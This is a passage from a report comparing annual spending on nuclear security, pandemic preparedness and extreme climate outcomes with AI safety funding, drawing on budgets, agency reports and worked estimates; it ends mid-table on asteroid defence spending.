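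### The international inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that some 180 countries are keeping their promises not to build nuclear weapons. Its regular budget for 2026 is €442.1 million, or about $500 million at the 2025 average exchange rate, according to *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025). Verification, which includes inspections, gets €171.4 million. Most of the budget pays for other work, such as administration, reactor safety, cancer treatment and farming.

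The IAEA's nuclear security programme, which helps countries protect nuclear material from theft and sabotage, gets €7.3 million from the agency's regular budget. The IAEA hopes to raise another €43.0 million in voluntary contributions, so about 85% of the programme's planned funding is not guaranteed. Much of the voluntary money goes through the agency's Nuclear Security Fund. The European Union, one of the fund's main supporters, has given nearly €67 million to the agency's security work since 2003, or about €3 million a year, according to its *EU Statement on Agenda item 3* (2026).

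If the International Atomic Energy Agency raised all the money it wanted, it would spend about $310 million on verification and nuclear security combined in 2026. But it has had trouble collecting even its members' compulsory contributions. In June 2026, it had enough cash to operate only until mid-August, and more than half its members had not paid for the year, according to the European Union's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026).

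The two biggest contributors, the United States and China, are a large part of the problem. They owe 45% of the regular budget between them and have increasingly paid late, according to Carlson and Tilemann (2026), in *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*. A country loses its vote only once it is more than two years behind on its payments. Both countries also make voluntary contributions, which let them choose what to support. Nuclear inspections are a public good, and Carlson and Tilemann complain that the United States and China take advantage of countries such as Japan and Australia, which pay in full and on time.

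Political interest has faded since the four summits between 2010 and 2016 where world leaders discussed nuclear theft. The summits led to more money for the IAEA's security office (The Foreign Service Journal, 2026), but hundreds of tons of uranium and plutonium remain in 22 countries. *Sustaining Attention on the Security of Nuclear Materials and Facilities* (Holgate, 2025) describes the field as going backwards, partly because earlier progress was so great that policymakers turned to newer risks. A shrinking budget can therefore mean either that governments have neglected a danger or that they have finished the easiest work.

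### Private foundations

Foundations gave nearly $50 million a year to nuclear issues in the late 2010s, according to surveys by the Peace and Security Funders Group, a network of donors. Estimated annual giving fell to around $30 million after the MacArthur Foundation, the largest donor, left the field. These figures are a few years old and cover research, advocacy and unofficial diplomacy, not just work on preventing the worst wars.

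Foundations can sometimes get governments to help pay for much larger projects. In 2006, the investor Warren Buffett offered $50 million for an international bank of reactor fuel if governments contributed another $100 million. The bank was meant to guarantee countries a fuel supply so that they would have less reason to build enrichment plants, which can also make material for bombs. Governments put up the money, and the IAEA opened the bank in Kazakhstan. A tally of foundation grants would leave out two-thirds of the original funding.

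### Whether deterrence counts as prevention

ICAN says nuclear weapons provide no protection against security threats, while NNSA says they deter America's enemies and reassure its allies. Whether the $118.8 billion reduces the risk of war or adds to it depends on which of them is right.

No two nuclear-armed countries have fought a full-scale war with each other. Several American allies that could have built their own weapons, including Japan and Germany, have relied on American protection instead. But there have also been dangerous false alarms. In 1983, a Soviet officer named Stanislav Petrov correctly guessed that a warning of incoming American missiles was a computer error. The lack of a nuclear war since 1945 doesn't settle how large the risk has been. Even if the risk of nuclear war had been 1% every year, the chance of getting through 80 years without one would have been about 45%.

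Deterrence could also make war less likely but still increase the expected number of deaths. Suppose that without nuclear weapons there would be a 2% chance each year of a war between great powers that killed 50 million people, for an average of 1 million deaths a year. If nuclear weapons cut the chance to 0.5% but such a war would kill 1 billion people, the average would rise to 5 million. These numbers are made up, but they show why evidence that deterrence prevents wars isn't enough to count deterrence as reducing catastrophic risk.

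The effect on a budget comparison is enormous. NNSA's nonproliferation account and the IAEA's verification and security work come to about $2.7 billion. Let *s* be the risk reduction from a dollar of weapons spending, relative to a dollar of that prevention work. The total in billions of dollars is then

2.7 + 118.8 × *s*.

If a dollar spent on weapons reduces the risk as much as a dollar spent on prevention, *s* is 1 and the total is about $121 billion, 45 times the $2.7 billion spent on prevention. If weapons have no effect on the risk, *s* is 0 and the total is $2.7 billion. If each weapons dollar does 2.3% as much harm as a prevention dollar does good, *s* is about −0.023 and the total is zero, because the weapons cancel out all the prevention work.

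There is no reason to expect *s* to be the same for every weapon. A submarine that can survive a surprise attack gives its government time to check whether a warning is real. Missiles in fixed silos are easier to destroy, which pressures leaders to launch them quickly. The American warhead account also includes about $1.7 billion in 2026 for guarding nuclear sites and moving weapons safely. That money reduces the risk of theft, but most of it is needed because the United States has decided to keep the weapons.

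### The 80,000 Hours estimate

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours puts "quality-adjusted" spending on preventing nuclear war at $1 billion to $10 billion a year. It first judged that governments and private groups together probably spent at least $10 billion. It then lowered the figure because much of that money protects only one country or helps it gain an advantage over another, and much of the rest goes to stopping the spread of weapons in ways that have little to do with the worst scenarios, in which countries use hundreds of warheads.

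The adjustment is sensible, but 80,000 Hours didn't calculate it by scoring each programme. The bottom of the range excludes at least 90% of the original money, while the top excludes little or none. The $2.7 billion for NNSA and the IAEA falls within the range, but the range is so wide that this is weak confirmation. Adding ICAN's total to the $1 billion at the bottom would make that figure about 120 times larger.

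Comparing this range directly with AI safety spending would also be unfair, because the $1.9 billion that donors and two governments expect to commit to AI safety in 2026 has not been adjusted in the same way. Some AI safety projects surely have little to do with the worst outcomes too.

### What Cooperative Threat Reduction achieved

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, it left nuclear weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus, whose governments had little money to guard or dismantle them. US senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar persuaded Congress to help pay for the work. The resulting Pentagon programme, Cooperative Threat Reduction, has produced results that people can count, which few other efforts to prevent a global catastrophe have done.

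Over its first two decades, the programme cost roughly $8 billion to $9 billion. By its own count, it helped deactivate more than 7,600 strategic (long-range) warheads and destroy over 900 intercontinental missiles. That is a little over $1 million per warhead, though the true cost was lower because the total also covers work on chemical and biological weapons. By the end of 1996, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had sent all their warheads to Russia, leaving it the only former Soviet state with nuclear weapons.

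The count overstates what the money achieved in some ways. Deactivating a warhead means taking it off its missile or bomber, not necessarily destroying it. Russia had also agreed to large cuts under arms control treaties and would have retired many ageing missiles anyway. ICAN reports that Russia still has 5,420 nuclear weapons, easily enough for a global catastrophe. Cutting an arsenal by three-quarters doesn't reduce the risk by as much if the remaining weapons could still destroy every major city in an enemy country.

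The programme's biggest benefit was probably reducing the number of governments with nuclear weapons and of poorly guarded places from which the weapons might be stolen. People disagree about how this affected the risk of war. The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 1993 that Ukraine should keep a nuclear arsenal to deter Russia, and Russia's invasion has made that argument more popular. But Moscow controlled the launch codes, and a Ukrainian attempt to take over the weapons might itself have started a war.

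Even a small reduction in risk would justify the programme's $8.5 billion cost. At $10 million per life, a nuclear war that killed 100 million Americans would cost $1 quadrillion in lives alone, so the programme would break even if it lowered the total probability of such a war by 1 in 118,000. It may well have done that, but this can't be proved by counting warheads.

Some of the most useful nuclear security work hardly appears in prevention budgets. Under a deal that ended in 2013, Russia turned 500 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium, enough for about 20,000 warheads, into fuel for American power plants. Electricity companies bought the fuel, so their customers paid for much of the disarmament.

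### Nuclear security and AI safety compared

The nuclear column covers NNSA's nonproliferation account, the IAEA's verification and security work, and the older estimates of foundation giving. The comparison leaves out spending on nuclear weapons and on AI companies' internal safety work.

| | Nuclear security | AI safety, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | about $2.7 billion | about $1.9 billion |
| From governments | about $2.7 billion (98–99%) | about $92 million (5%) |
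| From private donors | $30–50 million (1–2%) | about $1.8 billion (95%) |

Governments spend about 29 times as much on nuclear security as on AI safety, while donors give 35 to 60 times as much to AI safety as to nuclear security. Total spending on nuclear security is now less than one and a half times total spending on AI safety, down from roughly ten times in 2024, when AI safety spending was in the low hundreds of millions.

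That remaining lead depends on what one counts. Leaving out NNSA's counterterrorism and emergency response would reduce the nuclear total to about $2.2 billion. Keeping those and adding the Pentagon's threat reduction programme, which still gets a few hundred million dollars a year, would raise the total to about $3 billion, and including other countries' programmes would raise it further. The AI total also includes multi-year grants that recipients will spend later.

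The private figures may matter more to a donor than the totals. An extra $10 million would increase foundation giving on nuclear issues by 20% to 33%, but donor commitments to AI safety by only about 0.6%. 80,000 Hours suggests that donors may have better opportunities because the private share is small, since they can fund work that governments avoid, such as criticism of government weapons policies. But governments own all the weapons and negotiate the treaties, so a donor's money can reduce the risk of nuclear war only if it changes what governments do.

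## Budget records: pandemic preparedness

Of the dangers compared here, only pandemics have recently caused a worldwide disaster. Global spending on preparedness rose from $113 billion in 2016 to $267 billion in 2021, the second year of Covid-19. Governments have kept some of the increase, but much of the emergency funding has ended. Little of what remains is clearly aimed at engineered pathogens, which forecasters think are more likely than natural ones to cause human extinction.

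### World spending and the G20 target

*Closing the Deal* (2025), the G20 High-Level Independent Panel's report on pandemic finance, gives worldwide spending figures. From 2016 to 2020, the world spent just over $100 billion a year on preparedness and was still badly prepared for Covid. Spending peaked in 2021 and fell to $230 billion in 2022. The figures end that year, so they don't show how much of the increase lasted.

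Most of the money protects rich countries. In 2022, they spent about $122 per person, compared with $3.50 in low-income countries and $2.60 in lower-middle-income ones. Foreign donors and lenders paid for 78% of the spending in low-income countries, and many of those donors have since cut aid. The cuts also endanger the donors, because an outbreak that nobody detects in a poor country can spread to rich ones.

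The panel recommends that every country spend at least 0.1% to 0.2% of its GDP on preparedness each year, or $110 billion to $220 billion worldwide. At least $15 billion of that should be international money for things that protect everyone, such as disease surveillance and vaccine research. World spending was already within the recommended range in 2016 and above it in 2022, so the panel's criticism of where the money goes and whether it lasts is stronger than its criticism of the total.

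The $15 billion figure is a better measure of the gap. The G20 High-Level Independent Panel first proposed it in 2021 as an addition to existing spending, and excluded work that is also useful in years without a pandemic, such as strengthening health services and containing drug-resistant infections. The Independent Panel (2025), a separate group, puts the additional need at $10 billion to $15 billion.

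Economists whose work the G20 panel cites expect future pandemics to cost an average of more than $700 billion a year. An extra $15 billion would pay for itself if it reduced those losses by a little over 2%. That is a small reduction, but the size of the expected losses doesn't prove that the proposed spending would achieve it. The panel also has some interest in the answer. One of its co-chairs is board chair of CEPI, a coalition that funds vaccine development and could receive some of the money. CEPI and Coefficient Giving support the panel's secretariat, according to the National Academy of Medicine's *G20 High-Level Independent Panel on Financing Pandemic Preparedness and Response*.

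### The international bodies

The Pandemic Fund, hosted by the World Bank since 2022, is the main new institution to come out of Covid. It pays for disease surveillance, laboratories and trained staff, according to REPPARE (2026), a research group at the University of Leeds. By late 2025, it had supported 47 projects in 75 countries. But the G20 panel wanted it to mobilise $10 billion a year, and says it is still far from that scale.

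CEPI needs $3.6 billion for its next five-year strategy, or about $720 million a year. It had secured $1.1 billion when it launched the appeal. Some of that was left over from earlier donations by backers such as the Gates Foundation, Devex reported. In September 2026, Britain pledged up to £100 million (about $134 million), according to Newsroom America (2026).

The World Health Organization (WHO) coordinates the international response to outbreaks, and the G20 panel considers its funding at risk. The WHO also works on other health problems, such as malaria and tobacco use, so its total budget is a poor measure of pandemic spending.

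World leaders renewed their commitment to pandemic preparedness at a United Nations meeting in September 2026 (WHO, *World leaders renew commitment to protect the world from future pandemics*, 2026). A July draft of their declaration described the world as "still insufficiently prepared" (United Nations, 2026). Health Policy Watch reported that the United States provided $615.6 million for global health security in fiscal 2026, about 12% less than the year before. That money can go to bodies such as CEPI and the Pandemic Fund.

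### American budgets in 2025 and 2026

The main US preparedness agency is the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR). The next table shows its largest accounts in millions of dollars. The first two columns come from its final operating plan, ASPR (2026), and the third from ASPR's *FY 2027 President’s Budget Request*.

| Account | 2025 | 2026 | 2027, requested |
|---|---|---|---|
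| Developing vaccines, drugs and tests (BARDA) | 1,015 | 1,050 | 654 |
| Buying new products for emergencies (Project BioShield) | 825 | 850 | 725 |
| Strategic National Stockpile | 980 | 1,000 | 938 |
| Pandemic flu | 315 | 308 | 308 |
| Preparing hospitals and other health care | 305 | 307 | 30 |
| "Pandemic preparedness and biodefense" | 10 | 10 | 327 |
| **Whole agency, with smaller items** | **3,635** | **3,693** | **3,337** |

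Congress slightly increased ASPR's budget in 2026. For 2027, the White House wants to cut it by about 10% and end the main grant programme for hospital preparedness. About $105 million of the apparent cut to BARDA, the agency's research arm, is money for its staff and expenses that would move to another budget line.

The account named "pandemic preparedness and biodefense" would grow more than thirtyfold, but the increase would pay for making and storing ingredients for essential medicines in the United States. That could prevent antibiotic shortages in a pandemic, but it would do much less against a new virus than the vaccine research that the same budget would cut. The account names are therefore a misleading guide to what the request would fund.

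ASPR and three other health agencies received $6.7 billion in 2025 for medical countermeasures, meaning vaccines, drugs, tests and similar defences against pandemics and attacks. In ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026), the agencies estimate that they need about $53.5 billion from 2027 to 2029, or nearly $18 billion a year. Flat funding would leave them $33.5 billion short.

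That shortfall is slightly overstated because it is based on the White House's 2026 request. Congress gave ASPR's countermeasure and stockpile programmes about $675 million more than the request, and keeping that increase for three years would reduce the gap to about $31.5 billion. The estimate also doesn't account for competing priorities. Prashant Yadav, an expert on medical supply chains, said in CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* that the document lacks a cohesive plan.

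The stable budget of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) can be misleading. The White House proposed cutting it from $9.17 billion to $4.32 billion in 2026, but Congress provided $9.15 billion, according to ASPPH, an association of public health schools. *Chronic Underinvestment and Recent Disruptions Have Weakened U.S. Public Health System* (Trust for America's Health, 2026) reports that the CDC still lost about 28% of its staff between late 2024 and May 2026. *Experts Sound the Alarm* (Abramsky, 2026) reports that state and local governments have lost about $11.4 billion for pandemic response since the start of 2025. That is more than the CDC's annual budget, though some of the money would have run out anyway as Covid receded.

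### Panic and neglect

People who work on pandemics often complain of a cycle of panic and neglect, in which governments find money during an outbreak and lose interest afterwards. American emergency funding fits the panic half of this cycle well. The table draws mainly on the Congressional Research Service's *Infectious Diseases Outbreaks* (2017), with the bird flu figure from Lister (2007), in *Pandemic Influenza*, and the Zika timeline from KFF's *The Status of Funding for Zika*.

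| Outbreak | Emergency money from Congress | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| SARS, 2003 | None | – |
| H5N1 bird flu, mid-2000s | $6.1 billion by January 2007 | Pandemic flu gets $308 million in 2026 |
| Ebola in West Africa, 2014 | About $5 billion | Officials used some of the unspent money for Zika |
| Zika, 2015–16 | About $2 billion | Congress took seven months to approve new money |
| Yellow fever in Central Africa, 2016 | None | – |
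| Covid-19, from 2020 | Several very large packages | CDC's regular budget rose in 2022 and 2023, then levelled off |

Emergency money has tended to come once a disease reaches the United States. Before 2017, Congress regularly provided about $130 million a year for pandemic preparedness abroad. The emergency money for Ebola and Zika equalled about 54 years of that funding. While Congress debated the Zika request, officials drew almost $700 million from elsewhere, mostly the Ebola fund, which would have left less for a third outbreak at the same time.

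Some regular American budgets have stayed above their earlier levels since Covid, so the neglect in the "cycle of panic and neglect" has been only partial. The CDC's core budget was between $6.5 billion and $8 billion from 2011 to 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), and it has stayed near $9 billion since the increases that followed Covid. But prices have risen by at least as much, so the CDC may not be able to buy any more than it could in 2021. Regular American funding for global health security is nearly five times its earlier level of $130 million, although the two figures may not cover exactly the same programmes.

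Many provisions of the main US preparedness law expired in September 2023, and by August 2025 Congress had extended several only temporarily, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). The government has two reserve funds that could pay for the first weeks of a health emergency, but GAO's *Public Health Emergency Funding* found that only one had received any money in recent years. Overall US funding for global health, excluding emergency money, fell from a peak of $12.9 billion in 2023 to $11.3 billion in 2026, according to KFF's *Breaking Down the U.S. Global Health Budget by Program Area*.

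Covid seems to have raised regular spending somewhat, though most of the emergency increase was temporary. Permanent institutions such as the Pandemic Fund have lasted better than the emergency grants, but they now compete for shrinking aid budgets.

### Spending on the worst cases

Most preparedness spending deals with diseases that would not threaten civilisation. Official budgets rarely show how much goes to preparing for engineered pathogens, which is the figure someone worried mainly about extinction would want.

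Biodefence spending is a poor proxy for spending on pandemic preparedness. The American stockpile includes antibiotics for anthrax, which could kill many people in an attack but hardly ever spreads from person to person. ASPR has a $10 million programme, about 0.3% of its budget, for "Disease X", a name for an unknown future disease. Counting only that programme would be too strict, because vaccine methods that work against many viruses would also help against an engineered one. The agencies want about 65% of their estimated five-year budget to go to emerging diseases and defences that work against several threats.

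The next table compares several possible definitions with the $1.9 billion that donors and two governments expect to commit to AI safety in 2026.

| What counts as pandemic spending | Annual amount | Relative to AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| All preparedness worldwide, 2022 | $230 billion | 120 times |
| US medical countermeasures, 2025 | $6.7 billion | 3.5 times |
| BARDA and Project BioShield, 2026 | $1.9 billion | About the same |
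| Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants, 2026 to September | Over $150 million | At least 8% |
| ASPR's Disease X programme, 2026 | $10 million | 0.5% |

The last two rows each cover a single programme, not worldwide spending, so they can't show that AI safety now gets more money than work on the worst pandemics. They do show that the broad figures are almost no help in answering that question. Coefficient Giving has increased its biosecurity grants from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million by September 2026, but it still gives several times as much to AI safety.

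The Biological Weapons Convention is the clearest case of a body that deals with deliberate threats on very little money. Ord's figure of $1.4 million a year for its support unit dates from 2020 and may not match the current budget. Countries pay annual contributions to the convention, and the unit also seeks voluntary donations, for example to help African countries put the treaty into practice, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Canada is providing C$4.5 million over about three years for similar work in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region, according to the Government of Canada's *Strengthening the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* (2026). That grant, at about C$1.5 million a year, is not much smaller than the unit's annual budget in 2020.

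The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal system for checking that countries obey it (CBW Events, 2026), whereas the International Atomic Energy Agency budgets €171 million a year for nuclear verification. More money for the convention's support unit would not be enough to create such a system, because governments would first have to agree to inspections. Biological weapons have still not spread as widely as many people feared, and CBW Events gives the treaty much of the credit, despite its low cost.

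### Where AI and biological budgets overlap

The G20 panel warns that AI and advances in gene editing and DNA synthesis have made it easier to engineer pathogens. It also expects AI to speed up vaccine design and outbreak detection. CEPI now mentions AI-enabled threats in its fundraising, and Coefficient Giving runs its AI safety and biosecurity grants under the same leadership.

Some projects could reasonably appear in either the AI safety or the pandemic budget, such as the American and British governments' work on AI and biological threats, and part of the OpenAI Foundation's "AI resilience" programme. Adding the two totals could count such work twice. When comparing the two risks, it makes sense to put tests of AI models under AI safety, and vaccines and DNA screening under pandemics, since vaccines and screening would be useful even if an attacker had no help from AI.

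### Whether an AI disaster would bring lasting money

Covid cost the world about $13.8 trillion in lost output through 2024, and Jones uses the 4% of GDP lost during the pandemic as a benchmark for spending on AI risk. Yet many provisions of the main American preparedness law lapsed only three and a half years after the pandemic began. This is a discouraging precedent for people who expect a serious AI accident to persuade governments to pay for safety, because an accident that killed thousands of people would be a much weaker reminder than Covid.

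A disaster can also make prevention more divisive. The G20 panel says political disputes over Covid still make it harder to raise money for preparedness abroad. An AI accident might produce similar arguments over who was to blame, especially if it involved a company or country with many supporters.

The cycle also depends on having time to respond. Congress's seven-month delay over Zika was not catastrophic because the virus killed few adults and local spread in the mainland United States stayed limited. If the first AI catastrophe caused human extinction, later funding would be useless. Smaller accidents might give some warning first, but governments would probably spend much of the new money on preventing repeats of those accidents, as they did when they bought flu defences after bird flu.

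Donors to AI safety have roughly tripled their commitments in a year without waiting for a disaster, an encouraging difference from pandemic preparedness. Governments could also respond to an AI accident by making companies pay for tests and safeguards, so public budgets might stay small even if the accident led to a large and lasting increase in precaution.

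## Budget records: extreme climate outcomes

In 2025, the world invested about $2.06 trillion in limiting climate change and adapting to it, roughly 1,100 times the $1.9 billion that donors and two governments expect to commit to AI safety in 2026. Most of the climate money buys power stations, vehicles and buildings, many of which people would want anyway. Pandemic budgets similarly include a lot of ordinary health care, but on a much smaller scale. Work aimed specifically at extreme climate outcomes gets perhaps $80 million a year, less than a twentieth as much as AI safety.

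### What the $2 trillion buys

The 2025 figure is a preliminary estimate from *Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2026* (Abraham, de Aragão Fernandes and colleagues, 2026), an annual tally by the research group Climate Policy Initiative. Its latest detailed figures are for 2024, when the total was $2.008 trillion. The table divides that total two ways, by who paid and by purpose. Mitigation means cutting greenhouse gas emissions, and adaptation means coping with a warmer climate.

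| Climate finance in 2024 | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Private money (banks, companies, households) | $1.24 trillion | 62% |
| Public money (governments, state-owned firms, development banks) | $0.76 trillion | 38% |
| Mitigation | $1.907 trillion | 95% |
| Adaptation | $64 billion | 3% |
| Both purposes at once | $36 billion | 2% |

United Nations reports put average climate finance at a similar $1.9 trillion a year for 2023 and 2024, according to Climate Solutions News' *Global Climate Finance Hits $1.9tn a Year* (2026). The two tallies define climate finance in much the same way, so their agreement doesn't show that the definition is suitable for comparing catastrophe budgets.

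Energy, transport and buildings receive about nine-tenths of the money. Solar panels received $567 billion in 2024. Households spent $332 billion, a third of it on electric cars and about a quarter on small solar systems. Many of these purchases pay for themselves. Large new solar plants were 41% cheaper in 2024 than the cheapest fossil-fuel alternative, so a power company might build one even if it didn't care about the climate.

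Abraham and colleagues also count the total cost of each investment, not the extra cost of choosing a cleaner option. If a family buys a $40,000 electric car instead of a $35,000 petrol one, climate finance rises by $40,000, although the family paid only $5,000 more and may save that much on fuel.

Comparing only philanthropic funding avoids most of this problem. SRM360's *Who Funds Work on Solar Geoengineering?* (2026) cites an estimate that philanthropists gave around $15 billion for climate mitigation in 2024. The $1.8 billion that donors expect to commit to AI safety in 2026 is about 12% of that. In 2024, when AI safety funding was in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, the share was at most a few percent.

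Public climate finance for poorer countries is more clearly a sacrifice, but the official figures overstate what donors have paid because they mostly record promises. Rich countries reported $101.6 billion for 2024, but Rivera, McNair and Haro Ruiz (2026), in *The Climate Finance Files*, traced only $60.4 billion in payments. New public pledges to help developing countries deal with climate change also fell by more than 70% in 2026, according to Gabbatiss (2026), in *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31*.

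### Money aimed at the extremes

Under current policies, the world would warm by about 2.9°C by 2100, according to a middle estimate. Some researchers study the chance of much worse outcomes, such as far greater warming or the sudden collapse of an ocean current.

Solar geoengineering, the best-documented part of this work, would cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight, for example with particles high in the atmosphere or brighter clouds over the sea. SRM360, a nonprofit that publishes information on the subject, originally counted $267 million of funding through 2025. In November 2026 it removed $9.1 million that had mostly paid for broader German research and moved $3.7 million from later years into that period (*SRM Funding*, 2026). The revised total is about $262 million, and funders have committed about $150 million more for 2026 onwards.

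Spending averaged about $44 million a year from 2021 to 2025. More than a third of it went to one for-profit company, Stardust Solutions, which raised $75 million. Without Stardust, the average was about $28 million. Apart from Stardust's investors, the large funders are the British government, which has spent or committed $64 million, and two private foundations, Quadrature and Simons, with $50 million each. Coefficient Giving has spent or committed $16.7 million in total. Its AI safety commitments for 2026 alone will be about 60 times as large.

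These figures are probably too low. The Heinrich Böll Foundation (2026), which is German and critical of geoengineering, thinks the real amounts are at least three to four times its own count. It found 78 research projects funded between 2020 and 2025, but only 35 reported how much money they received. Even if SRM360 had missed three-quarters of the funding, the true average would be about $176 million a year, less than a tenth of the funding expected for AI safety in 2026.

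Much of the British money comes from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that funds risky technology. Its climate cooling programme has a budget of £56.8 million, or about $77 million. SRM360's *UK's ARIA Announces £45m Funding for 21 "Climate Cooling" Research Projects* lists the first grants. Five projects that plan small outdoor experiments get about £24.5 million, more than half of the £45 million, though this also pays for their laboratory work and modelling. Projects on ethics and governance get about £2.8 million. The largest grant, £9.9 million, is for thickening Arctic ice by pumping seawater onto it, work that SRM360 leaves out of its worldwide total. According to ARIA, only that team has so far used the programme's money to carry out an outdoor experiment.

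ARIA is spending twice as much on detecting climate tipping points, which are abrupt changes that keep themselves going once they start. ARIA's *Forecasting Tipping Points* describes a £114 million programme that began in 2025 and aims to have a basic early-warning system working by 2030. The programme concentrates on the subpolar gyre, a rotating current in the North Atlantic that could pass a tipping point within decades. The gyre also affects the larger system of currents that carries warm water north. A warning would reduce the damage only if governments used the extra time to prepare.

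Very little money currently goes to preparing to feed people after a global disaster. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) studies foods that people could produce if ordinary farming failed, such as seaweed. *ALLFED emergency appeal*, by its co-founder Denkenberger (2025), asks for $800,000 to avoid cutting the organization's budget in half, which suggests a full budget of about $1.6 million. Most of the disasters ALLFED plans for are not caused by warming. They include the darkness and cold after a nuclear war, so its budget could just as reasonably appear under nuclear security.

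The next table adds up these budgets, assuming that ARIA spends its tipping-point money evenly over five years.

| Work | Main funders | Approximate amount per year |
|---|---|---|
| Solar geoengineering worldwide, 2021–25 average | Stardust's investors, governments, foundations | $44 million |
| Early warning of tipping points | ARIA | $31 million |
| Thickening Arctic sea ice | ARIA | $4 million |
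| Food supply after a global disaster | ALLFED's donors | $2 million |
| **Total** | | **about $80 million** |

The $80 million total is a minimum. Research on ice sheets, ocean currents and very high warming helps show how likely the worst outcomes are, but most of it is funded through general climate science budgets, which don't list it separately. If the true total were four times as high, at $320 million, AI safety would still receive about six times as much.

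Martin, Elliott and van Osdol (2026) give a lower estimate in *The State of the ARC, Fall 2026*. They estimate that catastrophic climate risks receive less than 0.1% of climate philanthropy and around 0.001% of all climate finance, which would be about $15 million and $20 million a year respectively. The $20 million figure looks too low, since solar geoengineering alone has averaged more than twice that. They run an initiative that develops research programmes on these risks and they raise money for the field, which gives them a reason to emphasise how neglected it is.

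Britain is an exception to the worldwide pattern. If ARIA spread both its programmes over five years, they would cost about £34 million a year, more than half the £60 million the government planned to give its AI Security Institute for 2026.

### Why so little goes to the extremes

Geoengineering has little funding partly because many scientists oppose funding it. Hundreds of researchers signed an agreement calling for an end to public money for solar geoengineering research, according to Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026). That opposition may be weakening, since more than 250 people attended a summit on deliberate intervention in the climate in Reykjavik in October 2026.

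Critics question the safety and usefulness of climate-cooling technologies as well as the cost. Mike Hulme, a Cambridge geographer, told SRM360 that nobody can prove the technologies safe without using them on a large scale, when it would be too late to undo any harm. The Oxford physicist Raymond Pierrehumbert argued that ARIA's field projects would make it easier for reckless governments to use the technology while leaving the main questions about side effects unanswered. He also pointed out that carbon dioxide keeps heating the planet for millennia, so temporary cooling doesn't really gain time.

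Supporters reply that governments will make better decisions if they know what the technology does. Jim Haywood, an atmospheric scientist at Exeter, said computer models are too coarse to show details such as how particles behave in a plume of sea spray, and that only limited outdoor experiments can fill such gaps. This is a good argument for small experiments, but it doesn't address the concern about who might use the results. Someone who thinks the research does more harm than good would leave it out of the total, much as critics of nuclear deterrence leave out weapons. Removing both solar geoengineering and ice thickening would cut the $80 million to about $33 million.

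Martin and colleagues say that funders interested in catastrophic climate risk often can't find enough high-quality projects, which also limits spending. A large donation might therefore achieve less at first than one would expect given the tiny budget, unless some of it went to starting new research groups.

### How emission cuts reduce the chance of extreme warming

The strict total so far excludes spending on solar farms and electric cars. That is too strict, because cutting emissions reduces the chance of extreme warming as well as the amount of expected warming.

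A standard approximation shows how. If carbon dioxide settles at a concentration of *C* parts per million, the eventual warming compared with pre-industrial times is

*S* × log<sub>2</sub>(*C*/280),

where *S* is climate sensitivity (the warming per doubling of *C*) and 280 is the pre-industrial concentration. Suppose emission cuts lower the final concentration from 700 to 560. With a sensitivity of 3°C, warming falls from about 4°C to 3°C, a reduction of a quarter. But at 700, a sensitivity of about 4.5°C is enough to cause 6°C of warming, while at 560 it would have to be 6°C, which is much further outside the likely range of 2.5–4°C. The chance of 6°C of warming therefore falls by far more than a quarter.

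Part of mainstream climate spending therefore belongs in the total for extreme outcomes, but nobody has measured how much. Let *B* be the spending that is mainly for the climate, in billions of dollars, and *t* the share of its benefit that comes from preventing extreme outcomes. With the $80 million of specialised work, the total is

0.08 + *t* × *B*.

One could set *B* at $185 billion, the sum of the $134 billion of grants and $51 billion of cheap public loans in the 2024 figures. This roughly measures what funders gave up, since most of the other money was invested at normal rates or spent on things the buyers could use. It is far from perfect because it includes loans that borrowers repay and some grants that pay for adaptation, and it omits what companies spend because of environmental rules.

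The share *t* depends on how likely the extreme outcome is and how much damage it would do. If it would do ten times as much damage as ordinary warming, it accounts for about 0.1% of the expected damage at a probability of 1 in 10,000, and about 10% at a probability of 1%. The table uses these two shares and assumes that emission cuts reduce ordinary and extreme damage in the same proportion.

| Share credited to preventing extreme outcomes | Climate total | Compared with $1.9 billion for AI safety |
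|---|---|---|
| None, specialised work only | $80 million | AI safety gets about 24 times as much |
| 0.1% | $265 million | AI safety gets about 7 times as much |
| 10% | $18.6 billion | Climate gets about 10 times as much |

The answer reverses between the last two rows because the two budgets are equal when the share is about 1%. A well-informed person could easily choose a higher or lower share. The formula for warming suggests that the right share may be higher than the expected damage implies, because emission cuts reduce the chance of the worst outcomes especially sharply. However, if only about 60% of the $185 billion reached its recipients, as with the rich countries' promises, the share needed to match AI safety spending would rise to about 1.7%.

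The choice of *B* matters just as much. If *B* included all $1.9 trillion of mitigation finance, a 0.1% share would equal the AI safety budget, and a 10% share would be about 100 times as large.

Which version to use depends on the purpose of the comparison. To judge how much people are willing to sacrifice to avoid a catastrophe, it makes sense to leave out a profitable solar farm. A donor looking for neglected problems should include it, because it reduces the danger whatever its owner's motive and may reduce how much good an additional dollar can do. To be consistent, the donor would also have to give AI companies some credit for the ordinary product work that makes their models easier to control.

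## Theory: should spending be proportional to risk?

One way to compare the budgets is to divide each by the estimated probability of the catastrophe. AI safety gets about $7 million a year for each basis point (0.01 percentage points) of risk, based on the superforecasters' estimate for mass death, while asteroid defence gets about $150 million. Whether that gap is a mistake depends on what the next dollar would achieve in each field.

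### Spending per unit of risk

The table gives annual spending per basis point of risk per century. The mass-death and extinction columns use the superforecasters' estimates, except in the last row and for asteroids. The asteroid figures use impact frequencies, and the extinction figure counts only asteroids more than 10 kilometres across. *Risks from asteroids* puts the chance of such an impact at about 1 in 1.5 million per century.

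| Danger and annual budget | Death of over 10% of people | Extinction | Existential catastrophe (Ord) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids, $215 million | $150 million | $32 billion | at least $215 million |
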